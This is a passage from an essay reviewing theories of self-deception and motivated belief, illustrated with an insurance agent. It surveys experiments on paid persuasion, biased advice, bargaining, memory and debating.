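The theory may not need people to be good at detecting lies. In Bond and DePaulo's review, listeners disbelieved 47% of lies and 39% of true statements. If a sincere mistake sounds like a true statement, an agent who believes the pitch is 8 percentage points less likely to be disbelieved than one who is lying. If every client who believes the agent buys a policy, and each sale earns the agent 10,000 rupees, sincerity is worth 800 rupees per client, or 80,000 rupees over a hundred clients. The same belief might lead the agent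 to buy one bad policy. On these numbers, even weak lie detection could make sincerity worthwhile for people who make the same claim many times, though someone who makes it only once would usually do better to lie.

In *Get thee to a laboratory* (2011), the psychologist David Dunning suggested instead that people deceive others best by not caring about the truth. Someone who has never asked which policy is better has no guilty knowledge to hide and no false belief either. Dunning also thought many psychological findings count against the self-deception theory, and he wanted researchers to test it in the laboratory, as some have since done.

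Other commentators disagreed about whether self-deception needs an audience. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argued that it could have evolved for its value to the individual. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, thought that only an audience could explain it. He imagined a person who takes risks only when success seems more than 50% likely. This person is offered a venture with a 35% chance of success, which is high enough to make it worth trying. Evolution could delude the person into seeing a 70% chance, or it could lower the threshold to 30%. Either change would lead the person to take the risk, but the delusion might also spoil other decisions. Similarly, someone who always dresses too warmly could set the thermometer to read five degrees high, but it would be better to change the rule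 for when to wear a sweater, because the false reading would lead them to leave the potted plants outside on a freezing night.

Pinker's argument is convincing as a claim about good design. It also shows why an audience matters, since no change in an agent's rules for acting would hide what it knows from a suspicious client.

People who declare a belief may sometimes be addressing themselves. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue in *Protesting too much* that deceiving people places a moral burden on the deceiver, and that listeners may not find self-deceivers credible anyway. On their account, some declarations are signals to oneself, which would explain why they can sound like rituals and overstate what the speaker believes. For example, an agent who declares every morning that the product changes lives may only half believe it.

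### Reasoning for an audience

In 2011, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved to produce arguments and to assess other people's. People depend on what others tell them, but speakers may be wrong or dishonest, so listeners are wary. An argument can overcome this wariness by showing listeners that a conclusion follows from things they already accept. Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory differs from what the interviewer in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works* describes as the obvious explanation, that reasoning helps people understand a complicated world.

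A speaker trying to convince someone has little use for arguments against their own position, and can start with a fairly weak argument because the listener will object if it isn't good enough. But a listener who accepts weak arguments will be exploited. We would therefore expect people to be biased and lazy when they produce reasons and demanding when they assess someone else's. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to solve reasoning problems and justify their answers. They later showed participants one of their own justifications as if another participant had written it. Of those who didn't realize it was their own, more than half rejected it.

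Under this theory, people can come to hold a false belief without benefiting from it. An agent who has to recommend whole life insurance every day will think of many reasons for it. If colleagues recommend it too, nobody raises the objections that would normally correct the bias, and the agent may become convinced because the only reasons that come to mind are on one side. But the theory explains less about why the agent took that side in the first place, which depends on the rewards.

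### Approval now, error later

Melting Asphalt's *Crony Beliefs*, a 2016 essay by Kevin Simler, compares beliefs to employees. Most companies hire people who can do the work, but a property developer in a corrupt town might also hire the mayor's incompetent nephew to get its building permits approved. The nephew attends meetings and makes spreadsheets like everyone else, and the only clue to his position is that nobody fires him. Simler thinks the mind likewise keeps some beliefs because they help it predict the world, and others, which he calls "crony beliefs", because they impress people. A crony belief can be true, and one belief can serve both purposes. The typical signs of a crony belief are that its holder likes to announce it, gets angry when people challenge it and is reluctant to bet on it.

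The philosopher Daniel Williams defends a more careful version in *Socially adaptive belief*. People often reward others for holding unfounded beliefs and punish them for holding reasonable ones, and Williams argues that people form some beliefs in response to unconscious expectations of how others will react. In Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality*, he compares beliefs to maps that people steer by, but that others also inspect and judge. This goes further than Trivers's idea, because the believer doesn't have to be trying to persuade anyone. A new recruit who believes in the company's products may gain the trust of colleagues who already do.

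People are especially likely to favor approval over accuracy on public questions, where their mistakes mostly harm others. Suppose that a bad policy would cost a voter 10,000 dollars, and that one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. A mistaken opinion of the policy then costs the voter a tenth of a cent on average. The social penalty for an unpopular opinion is larger and comes sooner. Simler retells a story from the economist Russ Roberts about a colleague who argued at a picnic that minimum wage laws can cause harm, and found his companions edging away from him on the blanket.

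*The Tragedy of the Social Epistemology Commons*, an online essay, describes this as a free-rider problem. Accurate thinking produced the science and technology that make life comfortable in rich countries, but people who reject the science enjoy the comfort too. The benefits of a convenient falsehood, such as happiness or acceptance by a group, go to the person who believes it. The essay quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who calls the result "rational irrationality" and holds that beliefs respond to changes in price like any other good. In his example, soldiers readily believe that death in a holy war will bring them great rewards, until the battle turns against them and they run away. (A soldier might also run away out of sheer terror, with his faith intact.)

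The free-rider argument explains why a false belief can do the believer little harm, but not why anyone would adopt it instead of pretending to. Trivers's argument provides a reason, which is that pretence is tiring and sometimes fails. If an error costs the believer a tenth of a cent, even a slight advantage in sounding sincere makes the belief worthwhile. An insurance agent choosing cover for their own family has much more to lose, so sincere belief in the sales pitch should be less common in that situation than sincere belief in a popular public policy.

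The approval theories can explain almost anything, which is a weakness. Simler's list of social motives includes both blending in and standing out, so approval could explain either a belief or its opposite. A commenter on the free-rider essay similarly complained that one can find a status motive for nearly every human action without showing that status caused it. To test such a theory, researchers have to specify in advance whose approval matters and which belief will earn it.

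Much like Kunda, Williams (2022) argues in *The marketplace of rationalizations* that people can believe only what they can find rationalisations for, even if another belief would earn them more approval. When many people want to believe similar things, others compete to supply the reasons in exchange for money or social rewards. An insurer's training course might do this for agents, and a newspaper columnist for voters. If Williams is right, a welcome belief should spread when someone produces a better argument for it, even if the rewards and the facts stay the same. A good argument would also persuade people who have no stake in the belief, so the evidence for his theory would be that it persuades people who do have a stake more.

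### How a career could move a belief

These processes could gradually change a belief over a career. An agent might join an insurer thinking it only 20% likely that whole life policies suit most clients. Colleagues take the policies' value for granted, so the agent has to defend doubts about them but not praise. The agent could pretend to agree, but that is harder to keep up with colleagues seen every day than with a client met twice. When the agent comes up with a good answer to a client's objection, the manager praises it and asks the agent to teach it to new recruits. Nobody praises the agent for asking how many clients stop paying their premiums and lose money, so the agent stops asking. Promotion then gives the agent more to lose by having been wrong about the policies.

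This requires little bias. Suppose that each year the agent could come across four arguments for the policies and four against, all equally strong. Each argument in favor multiplies the odds by 1.25, and each argument against divides them by 1.25. An agent who considers all eight will stay at 20%. If the agent avoids just one of the four unwelcome arguments each year, and doesn't correct for this, the odds rise by a quarter every year.

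| Years in the job | Agent's confidence that the policies suit most clients |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 7 | 54% |
| 10 | 70% |

The agent's confidence never rises by more than six percentage points in a year, and the agent may judge every argument fairly. After ten years, the agent would probably say that experience had changed their mind, and would be partly right. Separating the effect of the rewards from ordinary learning would require knowing whether a colleague who heard the same office talk but earned a flat salary would have avoided the same arguments.

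### Wishful thinking without an audience

Simler suggests, without much confidence, that an intelligent species with no social life would make only small, random mistakes that it could easily correct. John Wentworth disputes the general social theory in his online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* His main example is a man playing the computer game *Civ* at ten in the evening, with nobody there to persuade. The man knows he should get ready for bed, but tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter. Wentworth also notes that people often defend themselves when apologizing would obviously serve them better. He accepts that the social theory fits some cases, such as someone who promises to pick up their partner at six, stays in an interesting conversation for another couple of hours and then has to justify it.

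Wentworth's own explanation is that motivated reasoning is a flaw that did people no good even in the distant past. In his account, humans have an old planning system that looks for whatever will feel good soon, and a newer one that considers the long term. The old system tries out thoughts until one satisfies the new system, and evolution hasn't had time to fix the problem. He says that if many other mammals reasoned this way, that would be much stronger evidence that the habit is useful. One commenter asked how anyone could tell whether a mouse does, and thought motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, because any mind that searches for good thoughts will learn to avoid unpleasant ones. Another pointed out that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket, although this has no obvious short-term reward unless the hope itself is pleasant.

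The people who underrated their own risk of Huntington's disease are a more serious example than the man playing *Civ*, and it is hard to see what they could have gained by persuading anyone else. A defender of Trivers could reply that a habit which evolved for use on other people also operates when a person is alone. That is possible, but as Wentworth says of similar replies, nobody would have predicted these cases from the social theory. His examples are good evidence that wishful thinking doesn't need an audience, though an audience may still have an effect. If people drift towards thoughts that feel good, those will include thoughts of praise or promotion. Wentworth's view also fits Pinker's argument, since Pinker denies only that private self-deception would be *useful*.

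### Where the predictions differ

Most of these theories predict that people will tend to believe what benefits them, so evidence of that tendency alone can't show which theory is right. Each theory also makes predictions that at least some of the others don't.

| Theory | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Self-deception helps to deceive others (von Hippel and Trivers) | People deceive themselves more when they have to convince someone who may detect a lie, and they persuade better as a result |
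| Indifference to truth (Dunning) | Persuasive speakers have no settled belief, so paying them for accuracy reveals no lean towards their own side |
| Self-signalling (McKay and colleagues) | People's declarations go further than their beliefs, even when nobody else is listening |
| Argumentative theory (Mercier and Sperber) | People are biased in producing their own reasons but much less so in assessing other people's, and open disagreement reduces the bias |
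| Socially adaptive belief (Williams, Simler) | Beliefs change when the group's approval changes, even if there is nobody to convince |
| Rational irrationality (Caplan) | Beliefs become more accurate when mistakes cost the believer more, even if approval stays the same |
| Short-sighted planning (Wentworth) | People are biased in private too, and even where the bias damages their reputation |

Researchers could learn most by keeping the reward the same and changing the audience. Suppose two people will each earn the same sum if a product turns out to be good, but only one has to sell it. If both become equally overconfident, Wentworth's explanation is enough. If the seller becomes more overconfident, the audience matters, and researchers could then make the buyer harder to fool. Von Hippel and Trivers would expect a buyer who spots liars quickly to increase the seller's self-deception. Under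 Mercier and Sperber's theory, a buyer who argues back should reduce the seller's bias.

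## Laboratory experiments that pay for a conclusion

Researchers have to show that a reward can change a private opinion before they ask whether an audience matters. The laboratory is a good place to test this because the experimenter can assign the reward at random and show everyone the same evidence. In the most famous experiment of this kind, the smaller payment changed opinions more than the larger one.

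### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave male students at Stanford University an hour of tedious work. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then another half hour giving square pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then said that the study was about expectations, that an assistant usually told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were, and that the assistant had not turned up. He offered the student either $1 or $20 (more than $200 in today's money) to do it instead. The student then told a young woman in the waiting room that the tasks were fun. Later an interviewer, who seemed to have no connection with the experiment, asked the student what he had really thought of the tasks. A control group did the same work and went straight to the interview.

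| Average answer | Control group | Paid $1 | Paid $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? (−5 to +5) | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Would you take part in a similar study? (−5 to +5) | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |
| How scientifically important was it? (0 to 10) | 5.60 | 6.45 | 5.18 |
| How much did you learn? (0 to 10) | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.15 |

The students who got $1 said they had quite enjoyed themselves, while those who got $20 answered much like the control group. The difference between the two paid groups was statistically significant only on the enjoyment question.

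Leon Festinger explained the result with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having thoughts or actions that don't fit together. A student who was paid $20 to call dull tasks fun can justify the lie by pointing to the money. A student who was paid $1 has a poor excuse for lying, so he feels better if he decides that the tasks weren't so bad after all, a rationalisation that changes what he believes.

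The $20 group was less enthusiastic than the lower-paid group, which is evidence against the view that higher pay makes people more sincere. If Festinger is right, an insurer that paid its agents barely enough to recite the sales pitch would end up with more agents who believed it than one that paid them lavishly.

But the students, unlike an insurance agent, had no stake in whether the tasks were enjoyable. They received a fixed sum for telling one stranger that they were. An agent who has sold whole life policies for years will earn more in future if the policies are good, and has a reputation to lose if they aren't. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, this kind of stake makes a belief attractive, and a large fee for a single lie doesn't create one. The fee may also be a reason for doubt, because someone who gets $20 for a small favour may wonder what is wrong with the tasks.

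The experiment was also small. Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 of the original 71 students, seven of them from the $1 group, which left 20 in each group. Two of the seven had admitted to the woman that the work was boring, and another had demanded her phone number so he could explain things later. Men who found the lie so hard to tell were probably less likely than the others to start believing it, so excluding them may have made the $1 group look more persuaded than it was.

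In 1967 Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones asked students to write essays against their own opinions for a small or a larger payment. The small payment changed attitudes more when students felt free to refuse, as in the 1959 experiment, but the larger payment changed them more when students had no choice. This offered a way to reconcile the 1959 result with common sense. On this view, being ordered to write the essay gives people an excuse, just as a generous fee does, and once they have an excuse, money makes the position more attractive. Most later researchers varied people's freedom to refuse instead of the payment.

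### A test in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested that later method on a large scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They modelled their study on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which students who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus wrote essays in favour of one. Croyle and Cooper had only ten people in each group and reported a standardised effect of 2.4, a size that few effects in psychology come near. This means the two groups differed by 2.4 standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a random member of one group will be more favourable to the ban than a random member of the other about 95% of the time.

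The new experiment recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries. At most universities, the students read that a committee was considering a large rise in tuition fees and already had enough arguments against it. One group then had to write arguments for the rise. A second group was asked for the same arguments, but the experimenter reminded them that writing them was completely up to them and asked them to sign a consent form. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other issues a committee might look into. Afterwards everyone rated the fee rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

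Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. Those who chose to argue for higher fees rated the rise 2.60 on average, and those who were simply instructed to do so rated it 2.66. The standardised effect was −0.03, with a plausible range reaching no higher than 0.04, whereas an earlier review of such experiments had put the typical effect at 0.81. The result was similar when Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who refused or who wrote the wrong kind of argument, and the laboratories did not differ by more than chance would explain.

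Writing the essay did have an effect. Students who wrote about other issues rated the fee rise 2.14 on average, and those who freely argued for it were 0.26 standard deviations more favourable, though still firmly against paying more. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random student from the essay group would be more favourable than a random student from the comparison group about 57% of the time. The comparison group was necessary because ratings rose even among students who didn't argue for the fee rise. Most students had rated it at least a week before the experiment, and those who then wrote about something else became about half a point more favourable, compared with a full point among those who argued for it. The first ratings averaged about 1.6 on a scale that starts at 1, so answers that varied at random had little room to move except upwards.

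Dissonance could still explain why the essay changed opinions, if the clash between essay and opinion is enough to produce it without the freedom to refuse. Students who argued for the fee rise did report more discomfort and inner conflict. But among those who had agreed freely, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up *least* favourable to the rise, the opposite of what one would expect if people changed their minds to relieve the conflict. (Those who hated the idea most may have found the essay most unpleasant and been the hardest to move.) The students may instead have persuaded themselves, because after five minutes of thinking up reasons for higher fees, they had more of them in mind. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out this explanation, which does not depend on discomfort. Some students may also have been saying what they thought the researchers wanted, since nobody paid them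 for an honest answer.

The replication did not vary the size of a payment, so it did not repeat the 1959 experiment, but it weakens the explanation of that experiment. If people change their minds because they lack an excuse, an instruction from the experimenter should have prevented the change much as $20 did, and it didn't. Critics argued that the method, rather than the theory, may be at fault. The students who received a plain instruction still rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9, so they may not have felt they had a real excuse. Sleegers et al. (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that their results raise substantial concerns about the method, and that much of the wider literature relies on samples that are too small. The claim that less money produces more belief now rests on small experiments and a doubtful mechanism. It is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the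 idea that higher stakes distort beliefs more, though its weakness isn't evidence for that idea.

### Learning one's side before or after reading the case

Giving people a side in a dispute comes closer to real work, because they profit if the facts favour that side. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues used the file of a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was claiming $100,000 from the driver of a car. Participants worked in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and one as the driver. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement, with every $10,000 in the case worth one real dollar. If they failed, a judge's earlier decision set the amount. Both also paid court costs, which rose the longer they took to settle.

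Some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the 27 pages of evidence, and others learned afterwards. Of the pairs who learned beforehand, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned afterwards.

Bluffing cannot easily explain this gap, because everyone knew their side by the time they bargained and had the same reasons to bluff. The roles were random, and everyone read the same file. The remaining difference is whether people already knew they were the plaintiff or the defendant when they read it.

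The participants also predicted what the judge would award and earned a small bonus for coming close. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, plaintiffs expected about $18,500 more than defendants did. The size of this disagreement is rather striking because it amounted to less than two dollars in what they stood to earn. The bias did not help them as a pair, since both sides paid for a failure to settle.

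Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original. This supports the direction of the effect, but its size may be smaller outside the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters in the competitions they studied shifted only about 21% as much as the average in laboratory studies of self-persuasion. To explain the gap, they suggest that experimenters may pick unusually divisive issues, or that journals may be more willing to publish large effects.

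### A commission for recommending one lottery

Babcock's participants were arguing for themselves, but advisers are supposed to serve someone else, so they must satisfy their conscience as well as their client. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment testing whether advisers satisfy their conscience by lying to themselves.

Each adviser saw two investments, both simple lotteries, and recommended one to a client who knew less about them. The adviser earned a $1 commission for recommending one particular lottery. The main groups differed only in when advisers learned about the commission. Some learned before they looked at the lotteries, and others only after they had privately evaluated both.

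To see why timing could matter, suppose the lottery with the commission pays the client $2 or $4 and the alternative pays $1 or $7, each with equal chance. The alternative pays more on average, $4 rather than $3, but the lottery with the commission never pays less than $2. An adviser who wants to recommend the lottery with the commission can therefore think of the client as someone who hates risk. That is harder for an adviser who has already decided that the higher average matters more.

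Advisers who knew about the commission from the start recommended the lottery that earned it over 60% of the time, compared with 33% for those who learned about it late. When the researchers left only a minimal justification for recommending that lottery, the figures were 53% and 25%. They then made the alternative plainly better, which in my example would mean that it paid $4 or $7.

 About 30% in both groups still recommended the paid one, and the timing no longer made any difference.

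That last result helps separate liars from self-deceivers. Nobody could honestly think the worse lottery was better, so most of that 30% presumably misled the client knowingly for the dollar, apart from any who were careless or confused. If a similar share would lie in the other versions, then roughly another 30% of advisers gave biased advice only when they had both an excuse and the chance to look at the lotteries with the commission in mind. This estimate is rough because different people took part in each version, but it suggests that the same commission can lead some advisers to lie and others to form convenient opinions.

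Gneezy and colleagues also asked what the advisers themselves thought. Those who had learned about the commission early had a better opinion of the lottery that carried it. They were also more likely to choose that lottery for themselves, which they would have had no reason to do if they had only been lying in their recommendations. These choices are stronger evidence than the stated opinions, because the researchers did not pay advisers to report their opinions accurately, and an adviser who had just recommended a lottery might praise it in a questionnaire to avoid looking dishonest.

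The timing effect may also have a rival explanation, that people like to be consistent. Advisers who learned about the commission late had already made up their minds. Changing their recommendation for a dollar would have meant admitting to themselves that they could be bought, so they may have stuck to their first judgement. On this account the late group was unusually honest, and the early group, which had no earlier judgement to contradict, may have been lying.

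The version with the plainly better alternative counts against this explanation. Advisers in the late group must have seen which lottery was better before they heard about the dollar, so a wish to stay consistent should have kept more of them honest than in the early group, but it didn't. The early group's own preferences are also hard to explain if its members were merely lying. Consistency could still be part of the explanation when the choice is closer, and it could affect the preferences too, if advisers chose for themselves what they had just recommended to someone else.

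### After the bonus has gone

In *Persistent Bias in Advice-Giving* (2017), Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche showed advisers three investments, the riskiest of which would appeal only to people who enjoy taking risks. Half of the advisers recommended it when they were offered a bonus for doing so, but only 4% did without a bonus.

The advisers then made a second recommendation, with no bonus for anybody. Those who could have earned a bonus earlier were still almost six times as likely as the others to recommend the riskiest investment. The increase was similar when they chose an investment for themselves. If the advisers had only been lying to earn the bonus, they should have stopped once there was no bonus, and they had even less reason to mislead themselves.

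Chen and Gesche offer a version of the consistency account. People want to think of themselves as incorruptible, which is hard for an adviser who drops a recommendation as soon as the bonus disappears. Repeating the advice, or following it, protects the adviser's self-image. On this reading, the bonus leads advisers to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided, but it isn't obvious that they hold a false belief about the investment. They had information about the risks, and may have talked themselves into a different attitude to risk or acted out of stubbornness. Babcock's participants, by contrast, disagreed about what a judge would do, which is a question of fact.

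Experiments with lotteries are better at showing that a payment can still affect people's judgments after the incentive is gone than at showing whether it changed their beliefs or their tastes. An insurance agent's opinion usually involves both. Whether clients would save on their own is a factual question, but how much a client should give up for a guaranteed payout is partly a matter of taste, and a commission could affect either.

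### Thinking badly of others when it pays

People can also excuse selfish behaviour by deciding that its victim deserves it. Rafael Di Tella, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and colleagues tested this in *Conveniently Upset* (2015) with what they called a corruption game. Two players each had ten tokens. One, the allocator, could take some of the other's. Meanwhile, the other player chose the price at which the tokens would be turned into cash, and could accept a side payment for choosing a low price that reduced the total for the two of them. An allocator who believed the other player was taking this bribe could feel justified in taking the tokens.

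The researchers let some allocators take up to eight tokens and others only two. Those who could take more did so, and were also more likely to believe that the other player was corrupt. The other player did not know how much the allocator could take, so the higher limit could not have made a bribe more tempting. The allocators seem to have thought worse of the other player when they had more to gain from doing so.

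A less cynical explanation is that people often judge others by themselves, and someone who has just decided to take eight tokens from a stranger has some new evidence that people are greedy. If so, the opportunity changed how the allocator behaved, and the allocator then thought worse of the other player because of that behaviour, without looking for an excuse.

Nadja Ging-Jehli, Florian Schneider and Roberto Weber later reported a null result in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (2020). In their game, a player could take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from doing harm, so a player who wanted the money had a reason to expect harm. The researchers paid for accurate beliefs and asked observers with nothing to gain the same question. The players were no more suspicious than the observers. The observers were needed because a difference between two groups of players doesn't show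 which group is biased. The evidence that people become suspicious when it benefits them is therefore weaker than the evidence that they read a lawsuit with bias, since a repeat of the original lawsuit experiment produced much the same pattern.

### Bad results that fade and come back

The experiments so far measure opinions within a single session. A career lasts much longer and gives people feedback that ought to correct their opinions. Florian Zimmermann's *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020) found that bad test results lose their effect within a month, and also examined why.

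Participants took an intelligence test in groups of ten. Each then learned how they had done compared with three randomly chosen group members, and estimated how likely they were to rank in the top half. Some made the estimate soon after the feedback and others a month later. Those who made it soon after responded to both good and bad news, so they had evidently understood the bad news and not rejected it.

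Zimmermann then asked people to recall the comparisons themselves. Those who had done badly remembered them less accurately than those who had done well, but the difference shrank when he offered a larger payment for accuracy. So at least some of the bad results were still in memory, and people could retrieve them when they had enough reason to try.

This fits the model of selective memory, in which people forget less when mistakes have worse consequences. But researchers have to be careful with the word "forget". Some participants may have remembered their bad results perfectly well and preferred not to say so until the payment outweighed the embarrassment. Others may have forgotten them without deceiving themselves, because people enjoy thinking about their successes and remember best what they have often thought about.

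An accuracy incentive can change the belief it is supposed to measure, because it gives people a reason to search their memories. A study that pays for accuracy and finds no bias may therefore miss a bias that affects the same people on an ordinary working day, when nobody pays them to remember.

Large rewards at work do not always have this effect. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly in a high-stakes tournament and learned their relative performance each time. The managers still expected to do better than they did, and they remembered their past results as better than they had been. Those with more flattering memories also tended to be more overconfident. This would fit with forgetting bad results keeping confidence high, but confidence could also distort memory, since a manager who can't quite remember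 last quarter's ranking may infer it from a general impression of being good at the job.

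## Experiments on persuading others and gaining standing

The managers in the tournament had two possible reasons to remember their rankings as better than they were. Believing they were good at their job was pleasant, and it may also have helped them impress their colleagues. To test whether the second reason matters, researchers have compared people who expect to have to impress someone with people who don't.

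### An interview about an intelligence test

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and sorted them into anonymous groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn 15 euros by convincing "employers", in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had scored in the top two of their group. The others didn't yet know about the meetings. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with a small prize for accuracy.

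Half of the participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would average about 50%. Those who knew nothing of the meetings averaged 57.8%, and those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%. People therefore overrated themselves by about eight percentage points without an audience, and expecting one added another four. This is roughly consistent with wishful thinking that occurs without an audience but increases when people expect one.

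The four-point difference is no longer statistically significant without one participant, who expected no meeting and put the chance at 5%. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with 400 people, they found a larger difference, 60.8% versus 54.4%. They also looked for other motives, such as avoiding guilt about lying or wanting to seem consistent, and found no evidence of them.

To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers needed to make some contestants more confident than others of equal ability. Before the meetings, they showed each contestant a ball that a computer had drawn from an urn of 20. The urn held 15 black balls and five red ones if the contestant was in the top two, and the reverse if not. A black ball therefore suggested a place in the top two, but on average one in four contestants would see the misleading colour. Someone who saw their chance of being in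 the top two as 62% should raise it to 83% after a black ball and lower it to 35% after a red one, so two equally able people could enter the meeting with very different opinions of themselves.

In the meeting, each contestant said one sentence stating their chance of being in the top two, and could name any number. Employers, who earned money for judging correctly, rated the chances of contestants who had seen a black ball 5.7 points higher than those of equally successful contestants who had seen a red one. The researchers estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised the employer's judgement by about a third of a point. Privately more confident contestants were rated higher even than others who named the same number, so something in their manner must have helped too.

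By this estimate, the four extra points of confidence that came from expecting a meeting would have raised an employer's judgement by only 1.3 points. Even this small effect is an inference, because all the contestants had expected the meeting and nobody could compare them with interviewees who had no time to build up their confidence.

In a third of the sessions, the employers first read a short guide to spotting liars. Von Hippel and Trivers would expect contestants to deceive themselves more in front of such an audience, but the contestants didn't know about the guide and so couldn't respond to it. Because of a fault in the randomisation, hardly anyone in these sessions saw a misleading ball, so it is also hard to tell whether confidence still helped.

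### Persuading people in writing

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) found in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* that people who were paid to persuade gathered information in a biased way, convinced themselves and then convinced others. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, 306 online participants wrote speeches about a fictional man called Mark. Some earned a bonus for making him sound likeable, some for making him sound unlikeable, and some for conveying whatever impression they had formed. Before writing, they watched videos of Mark and could stop at any break. In some versions he returned a lost wallet at the start and punched a friend later, and in others the order was reversed.

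Participants who had to praise Mark stopped watching sooner when the flattering videos came first. They ended up with a better opinion of him, and readers found their speeches more convincing. But someone who only needs material for a kind speech has good reason to stop once they have enough. Those who liked Mark more may have written better speeches because they had better material, rather than because they believed what they wrote. Mercier, who did not take part in the study, doubts that such biases count as self-deception, since no part of the mind is deliberately fooling another.

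Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, found a smaller effect than the Munich experiment. About 600 Americans took a general-knowledge test online. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own score, with a payment for accuracy. The others made the estimate before they knew about the essay. Both groups had answered about 24 questions correctly. Those who wrote the essay first guessed 23.2 on average and the others guessed 22.5, so the essay writers were closer to the truth. But they were less accurate about how they compared with other participants, thinking they had beaten 73% of them, while the rest thought they had beaten 70%.

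The essay writers gave their estimates after trying to persuade someone, whereas the Munich contestants gave theirs beforehand. Part of the small difference may therefore come from the reasons the essay writers had just written down, rather than from any need to believe them.

Some participants could also choose ten of their answers to check. Those about to write the essay had got 80% of their chosen questions right, about the same as on the whole test. Those about to estimate their score had got 67% right, because they picked questions that they were unusually likely to have got wrong, perhaps to settle their doubts. The essay writers chose flattering questions only in a repeat with 100 students in a laboratory, where the share they got right was 12 percentage points higher than on the whole test.

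Reviewers guessed slightly higher scores for people who wrote their essays first, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers compared these guesses with the true scores. In the combined data from people who chose their own feedback, greater confidence seemed to make an essay more persuasive. That calculation assumes writing the essay first helps only by raising confidence, but it might also help because the writer has not just admitted to a modest score. In the published version, Soldà and colleagues call the evidence on persuasiveness "suggestive", which seems right.

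### Four debating competitions

Competitive debaters try to persuade others in public, arguing positions assigned at random. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person in Munich and Rotterdam and two online, hosted by clubs in Amsterdam and London. Most of the debaters were students who travelled to several competitions a year, and success raised their standing among other debaters.

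In each debate, two teams argued for the motion and two against. The debaters learned which side they would argue, prepared for 15 minutes and answered a survey just before the first speech. They stated how likely certain factual claims were to be true, each of which would help one side. They also estimated the chance that teams proposing the same motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, which measures their confidence in the case rather than in their own talent. Finally, they chose one of nine ways to divide up to ten euros of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one whose cause suited one side.

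| How much more the proposers favoured the motion | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence in the case | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points (online only) |
| Donations | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

At the start of each competition, before anyone knew the motions, the future proposers and opponents had given the same answers to factual questions on average. A seven-point gap therefore opened between them within 15 minutes. Both sides seem to have moved, because at the online competitions the adjudicators, who had no side to defend, gave answers about halfway between those of the proposers and opponents.

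Donations showed no clear effect before the debate. The two sides' donations differed by 0.28 steps at the in-person competitions, but not online. The researchers suspect that online debaters rushed the donation question because it was the last and most complicated. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

The gaps also varied a lot between motions. The factual gap was more than three times the average for the motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. The estimate for the motion on seizing empty homes during a housing shortage was slightly in the opposite direction. The result of an experiment that uses only one topic could therefore depend heavily on which topic it uses.

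The estimate that debaters shifted only 21% as much as people in laboratory studies includes the donations, which barely changed. Some of the laboratory studies also resemble the debates much more than others do.

| Study | What people judged | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | The judge's award in the lawsuit | 0.93 |
| Hippel and Hoeppner's repeat | The same | 0.39 |
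| Schwardmann and van der Weele | Their own chance of being in the top two | 0.31 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Factual claims before a debate | 0.26 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Confidence in the case before a debate | 0.23 |
| Soldà and colleagues | Their own test score | 0.11 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Donations before a debate | 0.05 |

The debaters' factual beliefs shifted about as much as the Munich contestants' opinions of themselves did. Most of the difference between the laboratory and field results comes from the first lawsuit experiment and the experiments with paid advisers. When other researchers repeated the lawsuit experiment, the effect was less than half as large.

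### What an hour of argument changed

Debating did not consistently bring the two sides closer together, even though everyone had heard the same speeches by the end. The factual gap narrowed by about two points and the other two gaps widened slightly, but all of these changes could be chance. The study had a good chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, but could easily have missed a smaller change.

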